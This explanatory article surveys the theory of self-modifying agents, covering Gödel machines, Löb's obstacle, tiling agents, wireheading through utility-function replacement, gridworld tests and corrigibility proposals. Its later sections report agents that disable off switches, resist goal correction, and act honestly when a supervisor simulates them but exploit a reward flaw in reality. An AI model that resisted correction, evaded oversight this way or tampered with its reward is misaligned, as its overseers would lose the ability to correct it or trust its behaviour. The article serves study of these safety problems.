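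### A 2026 attempt to extend the theorem

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) claims to extend the global optimality theorem to another kind of self-improving program. In each loop, the program reconstructs its own source code, simulates that code for at most T steps, evaluates the record of the simulation, and outputs a modified version of itself, which runs next. Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that such a program can exist. By this theorem, for any computable rule that turns programs into programs, some program behaves exactly like the version of itself that the rule produces.

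To connect this loop with the Gödel machine, Zhang and colleagues replace two of its parts. The new evaluator accepts a rewrite only if the record of the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose time t₁ has not yet passed. The new modifier searches for such proofs as BIOPS does, and leaves the program unchanged if it finds none. They then define two systems as "rewrite-equivalent" if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and respond identically to the same inputs between rewrites. They argue that every Gödel machine has a rewrite-equivalent program of the new kind and vice versa, and conclude that the optimality guarantee transfers.

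The equivalence is less surprising than it sounds, because the replacement parts are the Gödel machine's own test and searcher. Zhang and colleagues call the two acceptance conditions "definitionally equal". The result shows that one can build a Gödel machine around a self-simulating loop, but it offers no guarantee for a program that evaluates its rewrites in any other way, such as by benchmark scores.

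Rewrite equivalence also doesn't depend on how many steps each system takes, but formula (1) counts every step. Simulating a program usually takes longer than running it. If the simulation were four times slower, the 10-step search in the example would take 40 steps, and the machine should execute the version of A that ends the search instead of discarding it. A proof about the original machine therefore doesn't show what the slower one should do. A designer could fix this by writing axioms that describe the slower machine. Schmidhuber's theorem would then apply to it directly, but the two machines would no longer always make the same rewrites. The construction also throws away any simulated steps after t₁, but a program can't undo actions it has already taken in the world.

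A further claim is that the program keeps its ability to examine itself throughout the series of improvements. Zhang and colleagues prove this for "viable" series, but their definition of viable already requires every program before the last to have the self-examining form. The lemma behind the claim covers only edits that leave the program's core unchanged, but a Gödel machine's rewrite may overwrite anything. In the lever environment, the best rewrite may delete the searcher, and with it the program's ability to examine itself.

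In the paper's main text, Zhang and colleagues write that a self-improver of their kind "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and only approaches it as the simulation gets longer, but in the appendix they assert the guarantee for a simulation of any length. The two statements are compatible only if the first is about programs that evaluate rewrites with a limited simulation and the second is about programs that require a proof. The guarantee doesn't cover current language models in either case, because they don't prove target theorems before they change, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that any of them has the complete access to its own workings that the construction requires.

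## The limits of proof and trust in a changed reasoner

A Gödel machine doesn't execute a good rewrite unless it can prove that the rewrite is good. Some good rewrites can't be proved good from the machine's axioms, and others have proofs that are too long to find. A rewrite that changes the machine's own reasoning poses a further problem, because the machine then has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet.

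### Good rewrites without a usable proof

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. In every such system, some true statements have no proof. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must therefore ignore some real improvements.

Suppose a machine spends a tenth of its time looking for a counterexample to a true claim about whole numbers, because finding one would earn a large reward. The search can't succeed, so a rewrite that removes it would free time for more useful work. If the claim can't be proved from the machine's axioms, the machine may be unable to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. A designer could add the claim as an axiom, but the stronger system would still have other truths it couldn't prove.

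A limited lifetime makes the proof possible. If the machine will live only long enough to check the first billion numbers, it needs to prove only that none of those is a counterexample, which it can always do by checking them one by one. But unless there is a shortcut, the proof takes as long as the search that the rewrite was meant to delete. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a realistic machine can't benefit from improvements that it can't prove useful within its limits of time and memory.

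Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, such as ever pressing a lever. No algorithm can therefore sort all possible rewrites into good and bad by their behaviour.

Schmidhuber writes that, by this extreme standard of triviality, only trivial improvements may be provably useful. He concedes more than he needs to, because Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program but allows proofs about particular programs. For example, one can easily prove that a one-line program that presses a lever forever will press the lever. A proof searcher can act on the cases it can settle and ignore the rest.

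Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. A machine facing such a problem could always improve its solver, but in general no algorithm can find the faster programs. Schmidhuber cites such results to show that one can construct environments in which a machine never proves a target theorem.

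He replies that these theorems concern infinite domains, whereas a typical Gödel machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited life. He adds that many computer science theorems count as trivial by Rice's standard, although scientists don't regard them as trivial. The reply works well against Blum's theorem, since the faster program may be faster only on inputs larger than any the machine will receive. It helps less with Rice's theorem. A life with just 100 binary observations has about 10³⁰ possible courses, so the machine can't test a rewrite on all of them and still needs a short proof, which a finite life doesn't guarantee.

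A commenter in the forum thread *AI reflection problem* doubts that the machine would make even one rewrite in harder settings. In the lever environment, it is easy to prove that the first rewrite beats waiting for later ones. But in harder settings, the initial program could be much better while the best strategy is uncomputable or cannot be proved best from the axioms. The commenter sees no reason why the search should succeed in such cases and found no convincing answer in Schmidhuber's writings.

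This objection is strong against rewrites that end the search. It is weaker against a rewrite that improves only the solver, because the machine would make the same later rewrites whether it executed or discarded this one, so they cancel out in the comparison. They don't cancel if the rewrite affects which proofs the machine will later accept or when it will find them. The machine then needs some reason to believe that the rewrites it will accept are good.

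### Löb's theorem

In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, posted to a mailing list in October 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that before a Gödel machine switches to a new proof verifier, it must prove that whatever the new verifier accepts is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible, even if the new verifier uses the same axioms and rules as the old one.

Let T be the agent's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Since one can encode proofs as numbers, □P is a statement about arithmetic, and T can express it. An agent that trusted T in general would accept "if □P, then P" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if □P, then P" only when it can already prove P itself. The proof takes four steps:

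1. Suppose T proves "if □P, then P".
2. Add the assumption that P is false, and call the enlarged theory T*. From step 1, T* proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So the assumption that P is false leads to a contradiction in T, which means that T proves P.

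Suppose an agent that reasons in T is considering a successor that takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor takes action a, then T proves that a is safe. To conclude that a is safe, the agent also needs the statement "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for actions that it already proves safe. If T proved it for all actions, T would also prove that all actions are safe, including harmful ones.

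The agent can trust a proof it already has, because it can follow each line and reach the same conclusion. The obstacle concerns proofs that the successor will find later. The agent could avoid it by working out in advance everything the successor will do, but a successor that predictable is of little use.

A successor with a weaker theory is easier to approve. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that everything provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic is true. An agent that reasons in ZFC can therefore trust a successor that reasons only in arithmetic, but an agent limited to arithmetic can't trust one that uses ZFC. If an agent approves only the successors it can trust in this way, each generation has a weaker theory than the last.

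Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 draft. Its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The announcement also explains the reason for requiring proof. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% risk of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive 100 rewrites is about 37%. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step.

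### Whether better axioms would help

The first replies to Yudkowsky in 2004 suggested that the machine needs to prove less. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed requiring only that whatever the new verifier accepts be either true or acceptable to the old one. Wei Dai, another member of the list, thought the right axioms would solve the problem without changing Schmidhuber's design. A designer could choose axioms that let the machine justify a new verifier only by proving that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster.

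Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. Proofs that two programs always give the same answer are familiar. For example, alpha-beta search, a shortcut used in chess programs, provably gives the same result as a full search. But Yudkowsky knew of no formal system for proving the expected utility of a shortcut that works only some of the time or of a theorem prover that rewrites other programs. Dai accepted that the machine would miss many improvements and could not repair faulty axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function.

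Dai's proposal deals with the claim that the two verifiers are equivalent, but it is harder to prove that speed is an advantage. Finding later rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, because a faster verifier also brings forward the harm from a bad one. By Löb's theorem, the machine can't rule out harmful rewrites on general grounds. The same difficulty affects Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine can avoid it by giving the saved steps to the solver, so that later rewrites happen when they would have anyway, but then it gives up the faster search.

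Participants in *AI reflection problem* later disagreed about Dai's solution. One thought it correct, while another objected that it requires the machine to take actions that would be good if its own theory were consistent. Such a machine could copy its theorem prover but could not justify copying the rule that allowed this, because it can't prove that actions that are good if its theory is consistent are also good without that assumption.

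### Building a successor of the same design

In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the problem into a small formal model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They treat an agent's future versions as part of its environment. The agent has to prove, rather than assume, that those versions will behave well.

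Their agent has a default action and a component called the suggester, which can propose another action with a proof in T that the proposed action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default. The agent doesn't need to trust the suggester because it checks every proof.

Suppose now that the suggester proposes building a successor of the same design, but with a default worth 0.6 instead of 0.5. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good, so the successor should be worth at least 0.6. The agent's designers can reason this way because they believe that what T proves is true. The agent can't reproduce the argument within T, so it can't approve the successor, even though the successor is plainly an improvement.

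If the designers give T an axiom that its own proofs are reliable, T becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show this with a version of the "procrastination paradox", which Yudkowsky described in 2013. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, which is its default, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. Either way the goal is met, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

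An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete this argument, so it presses the button. The lack of self-trust that blocks good rewrites also keeps the agent from putting off its task forever, and any remedy has to preserve this protection. The example depends on the relaxed test, which accepts any change that is no worse. Under the strict test the agent would press at once, because waiting is never better, and a small penalty for delay would have the same effect. Neither change would make the self-trusting theory consistent.

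Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle even when they compare a rewrite with carrying on unchanged. A machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that, after discarding the rewrite, it will accept a faulty proof that happens to install an optimal program. They conclude that it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than discarding it.

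That conclusion seems too broad. In the lever environment, a rewrite that starts pressing immediately earns more than any program that takes over later, even an optimal one installed by mistake. And if a rewrite improves the solver without affecting the search, the machine would find a faulty proof at the same moment whether or not it executed the rewrite. The argument does hold when a rewrite's value depends on the quality of the later rewrites the machine will accept, as it does for most changes to the proof searcher.

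### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to start with a strong theory and give up a little strength with each rewrite. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can then trust a successor that reasons in T₆. These theories are consistent under a standard additional assumption about infinite sets. But after seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ raises the limit to 1,000 rewrites but doesn't remove it.

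Fallenstein found another sequence of theories, in which each one trusts the next and the sequence never ends. An agent can therefore justify any number of rewrites, but the trust covers only statements of the form "for every time t, some condition holds", where a computer can check the condition for each t. "The agent does not destroy the world before time t" can be such a condition if the environment is computable. If a statement of this kind is false, it fails at some definite time. The guarantee doesn't cover "the button will get pressed eventually", because it is never too late to press the button.

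Discounted reward fits the permitted form if the discount factors and the utilities are computable fractions. To compare an action with the default, Fallenstein and Soares add the action's expected reward over some number of steps to the most it could still earn afterwards. This sum must be at least as large as the default's expected reward over any number of steps. If the action is worse than the default, the check fails after a finite number of steps, though a smaller shortfall takes more steps to detect. Soares (2014) proved a similar result in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* for environments that causal diagrams with a particular structure can describe.

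A simpler remedy is to leave the verifier unchanged. In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested handling rewrites of the verifier separately from other rewrites. A commenter in *AI reflection problem* went further and described a machine in two parts, a fixed program that searches for proofs and a replaceable program that acts. The fixed program can find many improvements to the acting program without having to trust a new reasoner, but it can never improve itself. Because both programs run on physical hardware, the acting program might also damage the fixed one. To guard against that, the fixed program would have to reason about its own future after all.

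One commenter on the 2013 announcement argued that so many AI designs are possible that work on a single formal model will probably be irrelevant to real systems. Yudkowsky compared the model to a description of perfect chess play with unlimited computing power. Such a description isn't a practical chess program, but he thought anyone who hopes to write one should be able to give it. The comparison supports working on the idealised problem, but it doesn't show that the solution will carry over to a machine with limited time.

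### Trust based on expected utility

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, fails for probabilistic reasoning. Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough, however. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the obstacle, but Fallenstein showed that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations.

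The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Then for every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. The researchers find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decision to trust.

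An agent that decides one step at a time must judge whether to trust its other decisions, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, choosing red has the higher expected payment. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself to always choose green.

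Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that the agent faces no problems of this kind. In their strongest theorem, each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but it must know that it will choose the action with the highest expected utility, and it must expect that choice to be worth at least as much as the best action it can identify now. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they regard the assumption as a weakness. Much like the self-trust axiom that Löb's theorem rules out, the assumption gives the agent confidence in judgements it has not yet made.

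The theorem also gives only conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, whereas a Gödel machine needs a reason to accept a useful change. Many useful changes save computing time, which the model ignores. Demski and colleagues want to account for it by building on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. So far they only conjecture that this will lead to a more realistic theorem. *Seeking Collaborators*, an invitation to join this research, mentions many unpublished results but warns that the theory is still a long way from yielding advice that isn't obvious.

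## Which reward function and which future behaviour are used

When a rewrite can change the agent's goal, "the expected reward of executing it" has more than one meaning. The agent can score the future with its current utility function or with the one it would have after the rewrite. It can also predict its later actions from its current policy or from the rewritten one. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent may ruin itself or keep its goal depending on these two choices.

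The example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It sends strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug, the agent can also send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win, and γ is 0.9. Keeping its goal is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. After the command, all moves score the same, so the agent has no reason to choose good or even legal ones. Suppose its play then earns 0.1 per step by the original utility function, for a total of 1. By the new function it earns 1 per step, for a total of 10.

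### Three definitions of value

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, each action also selects the agent's next policy or its next utility function. Let uₜ be the utility function the agent has when it decides at step t, and let hₜ be the history up to the end of that step. E is the average over futures in which the present policy chooses every later action. E* is the average over futures in which each action comes from the policy the agent will really have by then. An action's value can be:

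hedonistic: E[ uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

ignorant: E[ uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

realistic: E*[ uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

A hedonistic agent scores each step with whichever utility function it will have just after that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function throughout, but predicts its later actions as if no rewrite could affect them. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but takes into account that a rewrite will change its later actions.

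The table gives the value of each option in the chess example, counted from the step after the command.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts its actions from | Keep the goal | Change it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | later utility functions | present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | present utility function | present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | present utility function | later policies | 6 | 1 |

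Only the realistic agent values the change at what it would actually earn under the original goal. A fourth agent could use both later utility functions and later policies, but it would also value the change at 10, because "always 1" gives good and bad play the same score.

### What each kind of agent does

A policy that always sets the utility function to "always 1" is optimal for a hedonistic agent (Theorem 14). Utility can't exceed 1 per step, so the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. This policy reaches that limit in every possible future.

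Everitt and colleagues see this risk in reinforcement learning that optimises utility as measured at each moment. Suppose a Q-learner's reward comes from code it can overwrite, and while exploring it happens to send the command to overwrite it. From then on it receives 1 at every step, and its table entries climb towards 10. In the worst case, such an agent acts only to survive and collect its meaningless rewards, and becomes hard to stop. In milder cases it is indifferent to being shut down. The theorem covers changes to the utility function, but not the separate problem of an agent tampering with the observations that go into it.

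Theorem 15 assumes modification independence, meaning that observations and utility don't depend on the text of the agent's program. Under this assumption, an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the self-modification they make at one step. It predicts all its later actions from its present policy, so the modification doesn't change the future it predicts. The agent has no incentive either to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and it may damage itself by accident. An agent can make this mistake even if its model of the world includes self-modification, as long as the value it maximises leaves out the effects.

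Theorem 16 gives the positive result that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. For the proof, suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and the agent is considering a successor that would play badly after one particular reply by the opponent. If that reply has a probability of 1% and the bad play reduces the value of the game from 6 to 1, choosing this successor lowers the expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.045. Keeping the current policy would avoid this loss, so an optimal policy never chooses the flawed successor. The successor it does choose must therefore be optimal too, and the same argument applies at the next step.

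The argument holds only if the agent's belief gives every possible observation some probability. If the agent were certain that the opponent would never make that reply, it would calculate the same expected reward with or without the flaw. For a similar reason, the theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own actions lead to. An agent that never opens with its king's pawn may adopt a successor that handles that opening badly.

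Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the measure of performance is the realistic value itself. The theorem's substantive claim is that performance stays good through any number of rewrites. But it assumes the initial policy is optimal, whereas a Gödel machine starts with a poor policy and rewrites itself to improve. The theorem therefore shows that an optimal agent that values rewrites this way has no reason to make itself worse, but not that an imperfect agent will choose its rewrites well.

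### The present goal as judge

A Gödel machine uses the realistic value. Both sides of inequality (2) use the machine's current utility function, and the left side is based on what the machine would do after the rewrite. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function, and even the target theorem, but only if it can prove that the new version is better according to the old one. The chess agent could not prove this, because its current utility function assigns 1 to executing the rewrite and 6 to discarding it.

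A change could pass if, for example, it replaced a slow utility function with a faster one that always returns the same scores, since the time saved may bring more reward as measured by the old one. Everitt and colleagues therefore don't make the utility function penalise every self-modification. A penalty would block useful changes along with harmful ones, and the right exceptions would be hard to write.

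Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be met if the system's later versions also pursue it. Hibbard (2012) gave a formal version in *Model-based Utility Functions*. After every history, Hibbard's agent, π*, chooses the pair of action and next policy that has the highest expected utility under its present utility function. If several pairs tie and at least one keeps π*, the agent chooses one that does. Hibbard asks why an agent should "go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement", and notes that Schmidhuber's strict ">" has the same effect.

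Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that π* never changes itself. It assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. For the proof, suppose that after some history, switching to another policy π′ were strictly better than any option that keeps π*. Then π′ would do strictly better than π* after at least one possible next observation. But π* already picks the best available pair after every history, so π′ cannot do better.

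Hibbard argues that the proposition still allows the agent to improve its beliefs, because the model already includes learning by comparing beliefs with past observations. The agent needs this comparison because it can't use its present beliefs about the future to find out that other beliefs would predict better. The model leaves out the agent's physical machinery, so an agent might still have reason to give itself more computing power.

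Hibbard showed that one optimal policy never modifies itself. In Theorem 16, Everitt and colleagues drop the rule for ties and show that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications. They also point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents. In the chess example, the ignorant agent values both options at 6, so the rule for ties makes it keep its goal. But a bonus of 0.1 for sending the command would be enough to change its choice. The agent would compare 6.1 with 6 and send the command, although the true value of doing so would be only 1.1.

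### Changing the policy and changing the standard

The command in the chess example changes how the agent judges its options, whereas most rewrites change only how it acts. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes a system's rules of behaviour, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criterion that decides which changes are good. In neural network training, the weights are rules, the optimiser is a mechanism, and the loss function, which measures the network's errors, is the criterion. Koch counts a change as self-modification only if it comes from within the system under study, so a model that engineers retrain does not modify itself.

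Changing an agent's policy and changing its goal can have the same effect on its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action matches the policy's choice. An agent can therefore change its behaviour in any way by changing its goal. Ignorant and realistic agents treat a new goal as just one way of getting a new policy.

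The difference matters when the agent considers its next rewrite. Suppose a faulty rewrite makes the chess agent play worse, reducing its reward to 0.1 per step, but leaves its goal and its search for rewrites intact. Under that goal, reverting the rewrite is worth 6 and keeping it is worth 1, so the agent has a reason to repair itself. If the rewrite changes the goal to "always 1", good and bad play both score 10, and the agent has no reason to revert it. Koch argues more generally that changing the part of a system that revises its rules can impair its ability to detect or correct later changes.

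Koch describes a further difficulty, the "evaluative lock". If an agent judges a new criterion by its old one, the change is valid only by the old standard. If it uses some other criterion, someone has to specify that criterion and how it relates to the old one. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the agent uses the old criterion. A hedonistic agent in effect judges each new criterion by that criterion itself, so it adopts whichever one assigns the most reward. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of a current AI system that revises its own criterion. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that rewrites the code it uses to make improvements, still uses selection criteria set from outside.

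### A drink that makes later actions random

The theorems are about agents that know what each self-modification will do. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested agents that had to learn this from experience. The agent walks across a small grid to a gold coin, which gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of −1. A flask of whisky lies on the way. Drinking it gives a reward of 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that it makes at random, to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk. Drinking changes the agent's policy but not its reward function.

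After drinking, the agent moves in its chosen direction only about a third of the time, counting random moves that happen to go that way. On open ground, it gets one cell closer to the gold every ten steps on average. A delay of more than five steps loses more reward than the whisky gives, so the best policy is to walk around the flask.

One version of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement-learning agent, used Q-learning, whose target assumes that the agent will take the best action next. Another used Sarsa, whose target uses the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Training ran for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and the results exclude the worst quarter of the runs. The Q-learning version learned to drink the whisky and earned less than the Sarsa version, which learned to avoid it.

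The Q-learner makes the same mistake as the ignorant agent. It learns that the whisky is worth 5 and assumes that it will then walk straight to the gold. Stumbling around the grid in many episodes doesn't correct this, because the stumbling is never included in the target. When Leike and colleagues calculated the target from three actual steps instead of one, the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

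They attributed the difference to whether a method is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy methods such as Sarsa learn the value of the agent's own behaviour, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning learn the value of the best behaviour. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't determine whether an agent drinks the whisky. They compared four algorithms on a smaller grid, where the drink tended to push the agent away from the gold. As before, Q-learning drank and ordinary Sarsa did not. But Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy variant, also drank. Its target uses the action that the policy would have chosen next, not the one that the agent carried out. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy that tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, avoided the whisky.

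Two tests from 2026 used language models. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the whisky to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash only as an item worth 5, without mentioning random moves. With fixed instructions, both models took the item every time in the final round and had a median reward of 1. When they could revise their instructions after every three episodes, having seen only their rewards, they learned to walk around it and reached 44. The models with fixed instructions failed for a different reason from the Q-learner. They carried nothing over between episodes, so they could not learn what the item did.

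Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four other models only the grid, their identity and the available actions. Without any training, the models averaged between 43.8 and 47.9. The top score is suspiciously high. If walking around the flask earns 44, as in Gallego's version, a model that averages 47.9 probably drank in many episodes and still reached the gold quickly. Language models have no exploration rate that whisky could raise, so the drink harms them only if the environment scrambles their moves. Leike and colleagues left A2C, another learning algorithm, out of this test because it doesn't explore in the required way.

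### Resistance to correction

An agent that can foresee the effects of a change also has a reason to resist changes its designers want. In another of the gridworlds, the agent's path to the goal passes through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this off switch by pressing a button, but doing so makes its route longer. In Gallego's version, the direct route earns 42 if the agent isn't stopped, and the route past the button earns 38. An agent that is stopped loses 1 per step for up to 100 steps. Leaving the switch alone therefore earns (42 − 100) / 2 = −29 on average, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of its future presses the button.

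Langlois and Everitt ran the same four algorithms here. The two that had avoided the whisky disabled the off switch, and the two that had drunk it left the switch alone. Each algorithm either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, whether the changes come from damage or supervision. Designers can sometimes get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by treating the two cases differently. If a Q-learner records the move it intended instead of the random move it made, it learns that intended moves often fail after the whisky, and so it avoids the flask. But designers have to know in advance which changes are harmful and which are corrections.

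Accounting for supervision can also lead to deception. In a third test, an agent could exploit a flaw in its reward function for a reward of 3 or do the task honestly for 2. Before letting it act, a supervisor simulated its policy and stopped the agent if it exploited the flaw in the simulation. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the Q-learner is arguably preferable, despite earning less, because it makes the flaw obvious.

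The same reasoning applies when designers want to correct a goal. Suppose they want the chess agent to play instructive games instead of trying to win, and such play is worth 2 by its present goal. A realistic agent compares 2 with 6 and will give up almost 4 to prevent the correction. An ignorant agent values both options at 6, so it has no reason to resist, but it has no reason to refuse the "always 1" command either. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction as a drawback of realistic agents. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes to Schmidhuber the principle of judging the future by the current reward function, and describes a rock-collecting agent that follows this principle. If the agent considers how a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids its user and the settings of its reward function, and keeps collecting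 rocks.

A related objection is that a realistic agent may stop learning what its designers value. If learning means replacing one utility function with another, the agent has an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also have an incentive to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected reward. The problem is smaller if the utility function stays fixed and only the agent's beliefs change. In Daniel Dewey's proposal, as described by Hibbard, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from observed behaviour how much weight to give each one.

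For example, suppose the chess agent's fixed goal is to play the way its designers prefer, and it assigns equal probability to their preferring winning games and their preferring instructive ones. Playing the right way earns 0.6 per step and playing the wrong way earns 0.2. Guessing is worth (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, while finding out first is worth almost 6 if asking takes little time, so the agent now has a reason to keep learning. But it would still resist a change to its rule for working out what the designers prefer, so a mistake in that rule would be as hard to correct as a mistake in an ordinary goal.

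Other proposals are meant to make the agent accept changes to the goal itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a correction term to the agent's reward and proves that the resulting agent is corrigible, meaning open to correction. The term depends on the values that a second, hypothetical agent would calculate, and that agent does have an incentive to protect its reward function from drift.

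*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an existing goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. Each action also specifies whether the agent accepts or rejects an update that arrives through a designated channel. The new reward for an action is the long-term value it would have under the old goal if the agent rejected the update, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts it. The new discount factor is 0, so the agent compares only these immediate rewards and gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

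In the chess example, the best move scores 6 if the agent rejects the correction and 6 + δ if it accepts, so the agent accepts, even though the old goal values the corrected play at only 2. But the bonus δ is the same for every update, so the agent would also accept "always 1" if someone sent it through the same channel.

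## What the agent must assume about its environment

An agent that scores the future correctly and foresees its own later behaviour still needs to know how the environment will respond to a rewrite. The average Eμ in formula (1) uses the probabilities μ, which were known in the examples so far. Schmidhuber allows μ to be unknown, as long as it belongs to a set M of possible distributions, called the environment class.

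The machine cannot calculate an expected reward when the probabilities are unknown. It could instead try to prove that executing the rewrite brings more reward than discarding it under every μ in M. Schmidhuber's sample theorem about an input arriving within 15,597 steps likewise holds for every μ in M. Alternatively, the designer can give each member of M a weight, so that the weighted average serves as a single belief.

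### From any computable world to a known one

The widest classes on Schmidhuber's list contain all computable distributions, or even all limit-computable ones. A distribution is computable if a program can compute its probabilities to any desired accuracy. It is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to the right values, even if there is no way to compute how close they are at any point.

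Proofs that cover every environment are almost useless when the class M is this wide, because for any rewrite that changes the machine's outputs, M contains an environment that matches everything observed so far but penalizes the first changed output. The can-collecting robot can't rule out that its charger will start destroying robots tomorrow. A rewrite that leaves the outputs unchanged could still be proved better if it reduces computation.

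An agent can use such a class of environments by giving each one a weight. AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Hutter based AIXI(t,l), gives an environment program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. If describing the charger's sudden change takes 20 extra bits, the environment with that change gets about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one without it. But nobody can compute AIXI's weighted averages exactly, so a proof would have to use bounds on them.

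Schmidhuber proposed the Speed Prior in 2002. It gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute, which allows a program to make near-optimal predictions. Schmidhuber's example is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour, searches for hidden fuel depots, and earns reward in proportion to how long it lasts.

A narrower class contains only Markov environments, in which the current input identifies the state of the environment. The robot can then treat every low battery as the same situation, however it came about. The Markov assumption doesn't determine the probability that a search on a low battery runs it flat. In the earlier example, recharging beats searching whenever that probability is above about one in five. If the axioms guarantee that it is at least one in four, the robot can prove that the recharging rewrite is better in every environment in the class,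 without knowing the exact figure. Finally, the axioms may describe a completely predictable environment, which involves no probabilities.

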